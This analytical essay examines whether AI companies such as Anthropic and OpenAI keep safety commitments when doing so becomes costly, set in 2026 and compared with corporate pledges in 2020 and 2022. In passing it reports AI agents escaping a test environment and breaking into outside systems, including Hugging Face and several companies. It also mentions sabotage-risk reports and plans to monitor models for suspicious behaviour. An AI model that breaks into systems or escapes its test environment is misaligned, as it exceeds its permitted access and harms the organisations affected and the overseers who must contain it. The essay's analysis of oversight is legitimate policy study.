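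By early December the dispute had led to no reported investigation or fine. The first page of the attorney general's November suit cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not Senate Bill 53. OpenAI also kept to its older ratings. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* records that the company rated its November models "Critical" for hacking and "High" for biology and chemistry, and one of them "High" for self-improvement. The Midas Project has also accused Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, of failing to publish reports that the law requires, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

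### Which penalties are real

| Penalty for a broken promise | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|
| Staff resign | Leike left OpenAI and publicly complained about computing power |
| The board dismisses the chief executive | More likely after broken promises to investors; no comparable evidence for safety promises |
| The press criticises the company | Common for leading AI companies; three cases in 88 for missed emissions targets |
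| Share price or environmental rating falls | Researchers looked for this after missed emissions targets and found no significant effect |
| Customers leave or recruits turn down jobs | Mostly assumed, apart from what some recruits have told employers |
| A regulator punishes deception | Facebook paid $5 billion; California's case against OpenAI is undecided |
| California fines a company for ignoring its own safety framework | Possible since January 2026; no reported case |

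The largest penalty in the table followed a breach of a legal order, and no company in the table paid a fine merely for abandoning a voluntary safety or climate pledge. Companies that broke promises about AI have so far faced only bad publicity and the loss of a few researchers. Those consequences may be enough to make a company publish a report on time, especially now that California could fine it as well, but they are much less likely to make it give up a valuable product.

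The experiments on audience costs measured disapproval, which is easier to find than a penalty. For most of the promises described here, only the company's own researchers could plausibly have imposed a penalty.

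## Do commitments hold when keeping them becomes expensive?

The penalties for breaking a safety promise are usually small, so outsiders can learn a lot when a company keeps one at great expense. A real priority would explain that choice better than fear of punishment would. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced such choices in 2026.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about what such models could do. If its ability to build models got ahead of its safeguards, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" until the safeguards caught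 up, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had adequate safeguards.

Anthropic promised to hold back by default, but a clause in version 2, quoted by Mowshowitz, made an exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

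Anthropic broke some minor rules in the first year. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Reporting these lapses counts in the company's favour, because few outsiders would have found them otherwise. However, it then relaxed the deadline it had missed, lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six because it thought that rushed tests were worse.

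### The first real test

The policy first required something difficult in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. The fullest account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Holden Karnofsky (2026), who helped METR devise such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. He wrote that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy. Engineers had to build classifiers into the company's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling the models applied the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal they knew the leadership supported.

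Karnofsky worked on the policy, so he has reason to think well of it. But he admitted he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort, which makes his account more believable than praise alone would be.

The other half of ASL-3 was security against theft of the model's weights. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed this requirement. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people Anthropic had to guard against, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft by an employee.

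The explanation may be sound, but Karnofsky later wrote that stopping sophisticated employees from stealing the weights would have been an unrealistic goal in the time available. A company that can't meet a requirement has an obvious motive to decide it was unnecessary. The policy seems to have made Anthropic build better classifiers, but Anthropic changed the security standard where it was too hard to meet in time.

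### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

The next levels would have been much harder. People at Anthropic generally understood the old policy to mean that a model able to speed up AI research dramatically would need protection from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of having such a model within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

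On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with public goals and regular reports on risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

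A sincere company could accept this argument because a pause that made the world more dangerous would not serve safety, but a profit-first company would find it just as convenient. Outsiders therefore learn little from Anthropic's acceptance of it. Competition was not new either, since Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise in 2023 and had already written an exception for reckless ones.

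Karnofsky's defence relies less on changed circumstances. He said the poor prospects for regulation were not a very recent discovery, and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. In his view, such policies were meant to make companies prepare for dangers sooner, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He also wrote that he did not believe a policy like this would make any frontier AI company pause or slow down significantly on its own.

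If he is right, outsiders should never have read the promise to pause as a prediction that the company would pause. The promise may still have been evidence of how hard the company would work to avoid needing to. But he conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Karnofsky also explained why Anthropic dropped the promise before a pause was due. He thought the old policy was already distorting daily work, and that waiting until the last moment would encourage other companies to abandon their own promises as soon as they became inconvenient. Mowshowitz agreed that breaking a commitment openly and early was better than changing it quietly just before a release. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI also judged honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to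 weaken theirs.

### When admitting danger is expensive

If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a damaging pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models were not dangerous enough to cross those thresholds, or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

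Suppose a company can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold. If the model has crossed it and the company does nothing, harm follows that its leaders rate at 100. Declaring the threshold crossed prevents the harm but triggers whatever the company has promised to do. If the leaders rate the burden of keeping that promise at 10 on the same scale, they will declare once they think there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed. If the promise is a long pause that they rate at 80, they will wait until the chance reaches 80%. If they rate the pause above 100, they won't declare even when they are certain.

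A harsher promise can therefore make the company's statements about its own models less informative. If the company would lose 10 by declaring that a model has crossed the threshold, its leaders will say the model is below the threshold only when they think the chance that it has crossed is under 10%. If the company would lose 80, they could say the same thing while thinking the chance is 79%.

Anthropic was already having trouble with such judgements two weeks before it rewrote the policy. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

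Anthropic could have responded to the pressure by keeping its promise to pause and letting an independent body with no sales to lose decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Under the current policy, outside experts review some of the company's risk reports, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

### Did people rely on the promise?

Oliver Habryka had heard from Anthropic employees that the policy bound the company. He said employees had told him, for example, that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. He thought the company was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz largely agreed, arguing that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one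 another in future.

Much of the argument in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concerned Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Before the policy was rewritten, a critic had complained that it did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. In the later discussion he defended this reply, saying he had claimed only that the policy stated clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. He also agreed that people should now trust such policies less, because his case for them had always depended on governments turning them into law.

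Hubinger's defence fits his literal words, but someone who asks when a company will pause wants to know what it will do. Habryka pointed out that the text left out the most important condition, which was that Anthropic's leaders still had to think a pause was a good idea when the time came. If they didn't, they could change the policy.

Hubinger had probably believed what he said. According to Mowshowitz, he had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point, which he would have had little reason to do if he knew the promise was empty. Mowshowitz also says that Habryka had set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market put the chance at about 0%.

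Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more, writing that the first version of the policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety, though he thought talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier had mattered more. These admissions are good evidence because they embarrass his own employer.

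Thomas added that staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic was still publicly describing the old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. Companies often discuss changes they never make, and the board approved this one only shortly before its release. Still, outsiders who relied on the promise during 2025 didn't know that people inside the company were considering dropping it.

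It is unclear how many people relied on the promise. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific cases he had seen of someone making an important decision because of it. Ruben Bloom described being told in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and later that its scaling policy was the reason not to worry. His experience shows how employees used the promise to reassure people, but not how often those people took a job or withheld criticism because of it.

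### What the current policy still promises

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still contains promises to delay models, but they depend on what rivals are doing. The table compares how these promises and the older one apply to a model that reaches a high threshold before Anthropic's safeguards are ready.

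| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Hold back | Delay while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has good safeguards | Hold back | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival is at or near the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards if it admits the danger and presses for regulation | No promise to delay |
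| Rivals are close, and Anthropic can't tell how good their safeguards are | Hold back | No promise to delay |

The last row is probably the most realistic case, since leading companies are close together and keep their security measures secret. It is also the case that the revision changed most. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless its rivals had made commitments of their own. The first row shows that this is slightly too strong, but a company that doesn't want to delay can easily conclude that it lacks "clear evidence" about its rivals' next models.

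After readers questioned version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. It now adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. These statements leave a pause possible, but outsiders can hold the company to almost nothing in them.

Some of the new procedures are firmer. If Anthropic decides that danger across the industry is high but carries on partly because rivals would do so anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The trust, whose role is to represent the public's interest in how the company is run, can also request an outside review. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously. However, version 3.4 lets fewer of them check the company's reasoning. Anthropic had promised to share complete risk reports with all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises to share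 them with at least 200 people. It has a security reason for this, but the change weakens an important check on the company.

Anthropic has met two of its public goals. In February it set a goal for January 1, 2027: to find ways around its own biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with several months of outsiders' findings. By early April it had also met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects. Launching a project is much easier than completing one, and the company has since set more detailed goals for these projects. Neither goal required it to hold back a product, so meeting them is weak evidence of what it would do if safety and sales conflicted.

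### A threshold met in November

The kind of event that the old promise was meant to address soon arose under the rewritten policy. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of that increase and seems likely to speed up progress further.

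Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if developers achieve that in one year.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

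On November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, judging with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold by itself.

Under the old policy, as Karnofsky and others understood it, a similar finding would have required security against governments or a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders will review. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold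 implied. It did announce a delay to its next training run later that month, but it had not unconditionally promised to do so.

Karnofsky could cite the November finding to support his argument about measurement. Once admitting that it had met the threshold no longer triggered an automatic pause, Anthropic admitted it on the basis of a forecast, without waiting for proof. His critics could reply that Anthropic dropped the promise less than nine months before it would have mattered. Both may be right, because it is easier for a company to admit that it has met a threshold when the admission has few consequences.

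Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank, since a company selling shares can face legal trouble for hiding important facts from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped to use the crossing of a threshold to urge other companies and governments to act, but an amendment to a share prospectus is an unusual place to do that. Readers also couldn't judge the forecast, because the filing didn't identify the future models or how much faster Anthropic expected them to make its research.

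### The limits Anthropic refused to drop

In the week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it kept another commitment under heavy pressure. It supplied Claude to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, but would not let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Anthropic until February 27 to allow every lawful use. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

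Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully. Anthropic could not have known when it refused that any court would help.

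Anthropic's argument against a unilateral pause could also have justified giving way to the Pentagon. A rival might have supplied the same services without the limits, so Anthropic's refusal could not guarantee that the military would go without those services. By refusing, Anthropic would also lose any influence it had as a supplier. The company refused anyway, so the collective action problem can't fully explain why it kept one commitment and dropped the other.

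The size of the sacrifice explains more. Anthropic risked losing a large customer and some of that customer's contractors by keeping its military limits, but it could have lost its place among the leading AI companies by pausing for a year or more. To keep the limits, it only had to reject the new terms, whereas nobody knew how to build the security that the old policy seemed to require. The Pentagon dispute also involved no ambiguous measurements, so if Anthropic had accepted the terms, its staff would have known that day that it had given in.

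Mowshowitz concluded from the two cases that there is much more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later. The first has to accept the consequences straight away, while the second can benefit from its promise for years and then revise it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, in October by listing decisions that had hurt Anthropic, including the clash with the Pentagon, the delay to Mythos and very strict biological filters. Calvin's own list of disappointments included the loss of the promise to pause. Amodei chose examples that favoured the company but, tellingly, they were mostly things it had already done.

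Anthropic's limits on military use were also an earlier commitment that later became expensive, since the company had set them before Hegseth demanded that it drop them. Unlike the promise to pause, these limits described how the company was already behaving. A company may find it easier to keep refusing something than to stop doing something profitable. Outsiders could therefore give more weight to a promise that a company is already keeping, even before keeping it becomes expensive.

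The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic put these two limits above its government business. It may also have won admirers among staff and customers, but the government's response was severe enough that publicity alone seems a weak reason for it. The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic would make the much larger sacrifice of giving up its lead in AI for safety.

### OpenAI's "Critical" models

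OpenAI's commitment was stricter on paper. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development once a model reached the "Critical" level, until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. For hacking, Critical meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to say publicly that it was doing so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's old policy had a similar exception. Before 2026, therefore, both companies had made their promises depend partly on what their rivals did.

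In August 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment in July, OpenAI partly paused its work. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking, with restricted access. It later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could describe all three decisions as cautious, but the framework left it a different amount of choice in each.

| Decision | What the framework required | What OpenAI could choose |
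|---|---|---|
| Partial pause in August | A halt if a model reached Critical before OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards | How much work to stop and for how long, if no model had triggered the rule |
| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra | Sufficient safeguards before and during any use of a Critical model | Whether to restrict access or rely on other safeguards |
| No release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release without sufficient safeguards | Whether to improve the safeguards and release it later |

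If OpenAI paused in August because a model had reached Critical, it followed its own rule despite some disadvantage to itself, and that would be rare evidence that a pre-release commitment had worked. If the escape was the reason, OpenAI may have been more cautious than the rule required, or it may have had no safe way to continue. Internal records of when it first rated a model Critical would help outsiders tell which explanation is right.

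The restricted release is also ambiguous. The framework did not ban Critical models from the market, and OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. A company that wanted to sell Astra as widely as possible could have argued for a lower rating, but OpenAI accepted the highest one, which carried the strictest requirements. This counts somewhat in the company's favour if, as Karnofsky reasons, companies are under pressure to avoid such labels. But officially calling a model too dangerous for general use also attracts attention, as the critics of Mythos had pointed out.

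OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and received no revenue from a model it had already paid to build. This looks like the largest voluntary sacrifice, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and skipping one version would have cost it little if it already expected a better model within weeks. To judge the sacrifice, outsiders would need to know how much OpenAI expected to earn from GPT-6.1 Astra and whether it could have made the model safe enough to sell in time.

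### When written promises and conduct diverge

Anthropic's revision might encourage other companies to weaken their own policies, as GovAI feared. Most of the frameworks METR compared in December 2025 had conditions for halting development. Karnofsky hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's new approach, and if they do, fewer frameworks will have such conditions. That might happen because companies have become less careful, or because they have stopped making promises they would never have kept.

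Anthropic's conduct did not always match its written policies in 2026. It weakened its policy in February, then was more cautious than the new version required when it held back Mythos Preview in April. But someone relying on the 2023 version would have wrongly expected Anthropic to stop before reaching its November threshold without the required security.

Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy of this kind. OpenAI's August pause is the most interesting case for that prediction. He was too pessimistic only if the framework, rather than the escape, caused the pause and the pause set OpenAI back by more than a few weeks.

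## Are promises made in a crisis more or less informative?

OpenAI's August pause came during a crisis for the whole AI industry, and its rivals made several new safety promises over the following months. A crisis should make insincere promises more likely, because it raises the reward for saying the right thing. But it also forces companies to make choices they could otherwise postpone, and those choices can show their priorities.

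Suppose again that 30 of 100 companies are sincere. In a quiet year, 18 sincere companies and 14 insincere ones speak up for a cause, so a company that speaks up has a 56% chance of being sincere. Then a scandal makes silence embarrassing. All 30 sincere companies and 63 insincere ones speak up, so the chance falls to 32%.

The prediction about acts is less certain. In the earlier example, a profit-first company would lose 12 by delaying a model, so it wouldn't delay to win trust worth 10. If a crisis makes that trust worth 20, the profit-first company has a reason to delay too, unless the crisis also makes the delay more expensive. Outsiders therefore learn more from costly acts in a crisis only if the loss grows faster than the value of the trust gained. Enough time has passed since two earlier crises, in 2020 and 2022, to compare what companies said with what they did.

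### Racial-justice pledges in 2020

In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Within weeks, many large companies had condemned racism and promised money or jobs. The Washington Post added up the pledges of America's 50 biggest public companies in *Corporate America's $50 billion promise* (2021). The total was $49.5 billion, but $45.2 billion of it was loans and investments, such as mortgages, from which the companies could profit. A bank that lends to people it used to turn away may be changing its conduct, but it gives up little if it expects to profit from the loans. The other pledges, about $4.2 billion in grants, were a clearer sacrifice.

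In *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) compared how much American public companies said about diversity with the sex and race of their employees. Some companies said far more than the makeup of their workforces would suggest. These companies received better ratings for social responsibility and attracted more money from funds that invest on that basis, but they were also more likely to be penalised for discrimination. The study also covers years before 2020, so it tests talk about diversity in general more than the pledges made in the summer of 2020.

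A company that has few Black employees and sincerely wants more might also talk a great deal about diversity, and Baker and colleagues' measure would classify it as an exaggerator. The penalties make sincerity a less likely explanation for the group as a whole, although a penalty can come years after the conduct it punishes. Whatever the companies' motives, the rating agencies and funds rewarded them for talking about diversity, and a crisis increases that reward.

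Bloomberg reached a more favourable result in *Corporate America Promised to Hire a Lot More People of Color. It Actually Did* (2023). Its journalists examined the workforce reports of 88 of the largest American companies and found that these companies had added more than 300,000 jobs in 2021, with people of colour accounting for 94% of the increase. This figure describes the net change in the workforce, not the people hired. Suppose a company has 70 white employees and 30 others. Ten white employees retire and the company hires 20 people, 11 of them white. It now has 71 white employees and 39 others, so people of colour account for 90% of its growth but only 45% of its hires.

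The workforces did become more diverse, but this may be partly because older white workers were retiring, younger Americans are more diverse, and employers were short of staff in 2021. Bloomberg did not compare these companies with similar ones that had made no pledge, so it is unclear how much of the change the pledges caused.

The pressure later reversed. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions, which encouraged lawsuits against employers, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against diversity programmes. Google had promised in June 2020 to raise the share of its leaders from underrepresented groups by 30% by 2025, but in February 2025 it told staff that it would stop setting such hiring targets. Walmart had promised $100 million over five years for a centre for racial equity, and said in late 2024 that it would not renew the commitment.

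Neither decision proves that the original pledge was insincere, since a target that was merely unusual in 2020 carried a legal risk by 2025. Still, outsiders learned more from the second period, because companies responded differently from one another. In January 2025, more than 98% of shareholder votes supported Costco's board in opposing a proposal aimed at the company's diversity programme. Costco kept the programme even after 19 state attorneys general demanded that it stop. In the summer of 2020, supporting diversity brought companies mostly praise, so Costco could have done it whatever its priorities were.

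### Leaving Russia in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Yale team led by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld published a list of how companies were responding. It eventually named over 1,000 companies that had announced they were cutting back in Russia by more than the law required. Evenett and Pisani later counted completed sales in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia* (2022), and their result appeared to flatly contradict the Yale list.

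| | Yale list | Evenett and Pisani |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Companies whose response the team could find, including some with no Russian subsidiary | 1,404 companies from the EU and G7 countries that owned Russian subsidiaries |
| What counts | An announcement of a cutback, from a complete exit to a pause in some activities | The confirmed sale or closure of at least one subsidiary |
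| Result | More than 1,000 companies | Fewer than 9% by late November 2022 |

The two counts measure different things, so dividing one by the other would not show how many companies broke their word. A manufacturer that stopped shipping goods to Russia could keep its promise in full without selling any assets. A company that suspended its Russian factory appears on the Yale list, but Evenett and Pisani would correctly count it as an owner that had not left. Their sample also included many little-known businesses that had never announced anything. Sonnenfeld and his colleagues objected that some of these were not really Western companies, because Russians controlled them. Removing such companies would raise the percentage of completed exits, but it would still be well below what the announcements had suggested.

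Delay also explains part of the gap. Sellers needed approval from the Russian government, which later demanded large discounts and a payment to the state. Heineken announced in March 2022 that it would leave, but completed the sale only in August 2023, for one euro and at an expected loss of €300 million. The Danish brewer Carlsberg had already found a buyer when the Russian state took control of its Russian business in the summer of 2023. A list made at the end of 2022 would have counted both as companies that had promised to leave and hadn't.

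Companies that left Russia often gave up less than their size suggested. According to Evenett and Pisani, the exits accounted for 15.3% of the employees of the Western companies in their sample but only 6.5% of the pre-tax profit. Some sellers also kept the option to return. Renault sold its stake in the carmaker Avtovaz for a symbolic rouble, with the right to buy it back within six years.

In both crises, public commitments spread quickly but what organisations did varied much more, as the two predictions suggest. The Russian case also shows that an outsider who checks too early can mistake a slow company for an insincere one, and that wording matters. "We are suspending operations" and "we will sell our business by June" got similar headlines, but only the second gave outsiders a specific action and a date by which to check it.

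### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

The AI companies' crisis began on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the later disclosures by date. On July 30 Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta reported an incident in August. In September Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

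On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. It proposed three steps. First, companies would permanently host outside evaluators and give them access like that of employees. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law makes some agreements between rivals risky. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

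Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their agreement is weak evidence of their priorities because, like Anthropic's June statement about the option of a pause, it required nothing of a company until its rivals joined in.

President Trump dismissed the calls, asking when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as an attack, but on the signalling view it would count in the executives' favour, because few insincere companies would ask for rules that could ruin them. Whether it does depends on how likely the executives thought such rules were. Suppose a strict law would cost a company 100, and its chief executive thinks endorsing it raises its chance of passing by two percentage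 points. The endorsement then has an expected cost of only 2, which a little good publicity could cover.

When executives asked for an AI law in September 2026, Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. The House of Representatives had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed (as WLRN reported). The executives may not have chosen the timing for that reason.

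Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Tech Trenches treats the release as a sign that the essay was marketing. The release didn't break any promise, since Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but it shows how little the word "slow" had committed the company to.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page document. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* includes most of their text.

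| Layer | What each company promised | What outsiders would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and use for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to ensure that they don't break into systems | Which results would make the company stop |
| Internal checking team | To give a team the job of confirming that the controls work and that problems are fixed | Whether the team can block a launch |
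| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess the controls | Who chooses the auditor, what it can see and what it can publish |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | How soon, and what happens if they don't |

The accord creates no new legal requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine noted, and no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

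The signatures give an outsider almost no help in comparing the six companies, because all of them signed. They did so in front of a president who had just promised not to restrict their technology, and refusing would have meant a public quarrel with the White House during a safety scandal. NEPM also reported that companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised them before. Amodei and the White House disagreed in public about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (both quoted by Basu).

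The accord is more useful as a standard for judging later conduct. Anyone can ask a company whether it has an outside auditor and who that auditor is. The companies also wrote that they were committed to these steps whether or not a law required them, so none can say that it was waiting for Congress. A company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls might face a consumer-protection case like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

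### The bill that failed the same day

On the day of the accord, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill for mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets any senator stop a bill by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office. Several reports said that the Senate had blocked the bill, but the Senate never voted on it, so nobody knows how much support it had.

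The coincidence fits the theory that voluntary promises weaken demand for a law. At the White House that day, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Politicians who opposed new rules could now point to the accord as an alternative.

But it's hard to blame the accord for the bill's failure. That morning, before the companies signed, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties had already stalled. Johnson had urged patience two weeks earlier. Senators may have known that an accord was coming, and some may have pushed less hard because of it, but there is no public evidence that any signatory asked Cruz to object. The accord's effect on Congress would be easier to see in 2027, if legislators who once supported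 mandatory audits began to cite it as a reason to wait.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

The November 30 announcement was different because Anthropic had already acted. Amodei said that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

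The company also moved staff. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable had already switched to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that they came from the teams that advance frontier models. These moves may reveal more about the company's priorities than the delay does, because a training run can start a few weeks late for many reasons, but a company rarely reassigns its scarcest specialists without good reason.

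In a comment on the StanislavKrym post, Archimedes asked how anyone could rule out that Anthropic was passing off an ordinary gap between projects as a "delay". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for the later stages of training them. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception.

Anthropic's share prospectus is better evidence. On October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, Tech Trenches found. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, believes that Anthropic delayed something. The prospectus also listed losing ground to competitors as a risk of such measures. The passage Tech Trenches quotes does not mention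 alignment as a reason for the delay, whereas the essay gave alignment and security equal weight. The company may have had both reasons from the start, or it may have added alignment to make the story more appealing to a wider audience.

By the scheme that Quek devised for costly signals, the promises and acts of that autumn fall into different groups.

| Promise or act | Kind of cost | How strong the signal is |
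|---|---|---|
| Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorse a slowdown | Close to none; a little embarrassment if they later oppose one | Very weak |
| Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | Tied hands at first, then installments once they arrive | Moderate, if they see what employees see |
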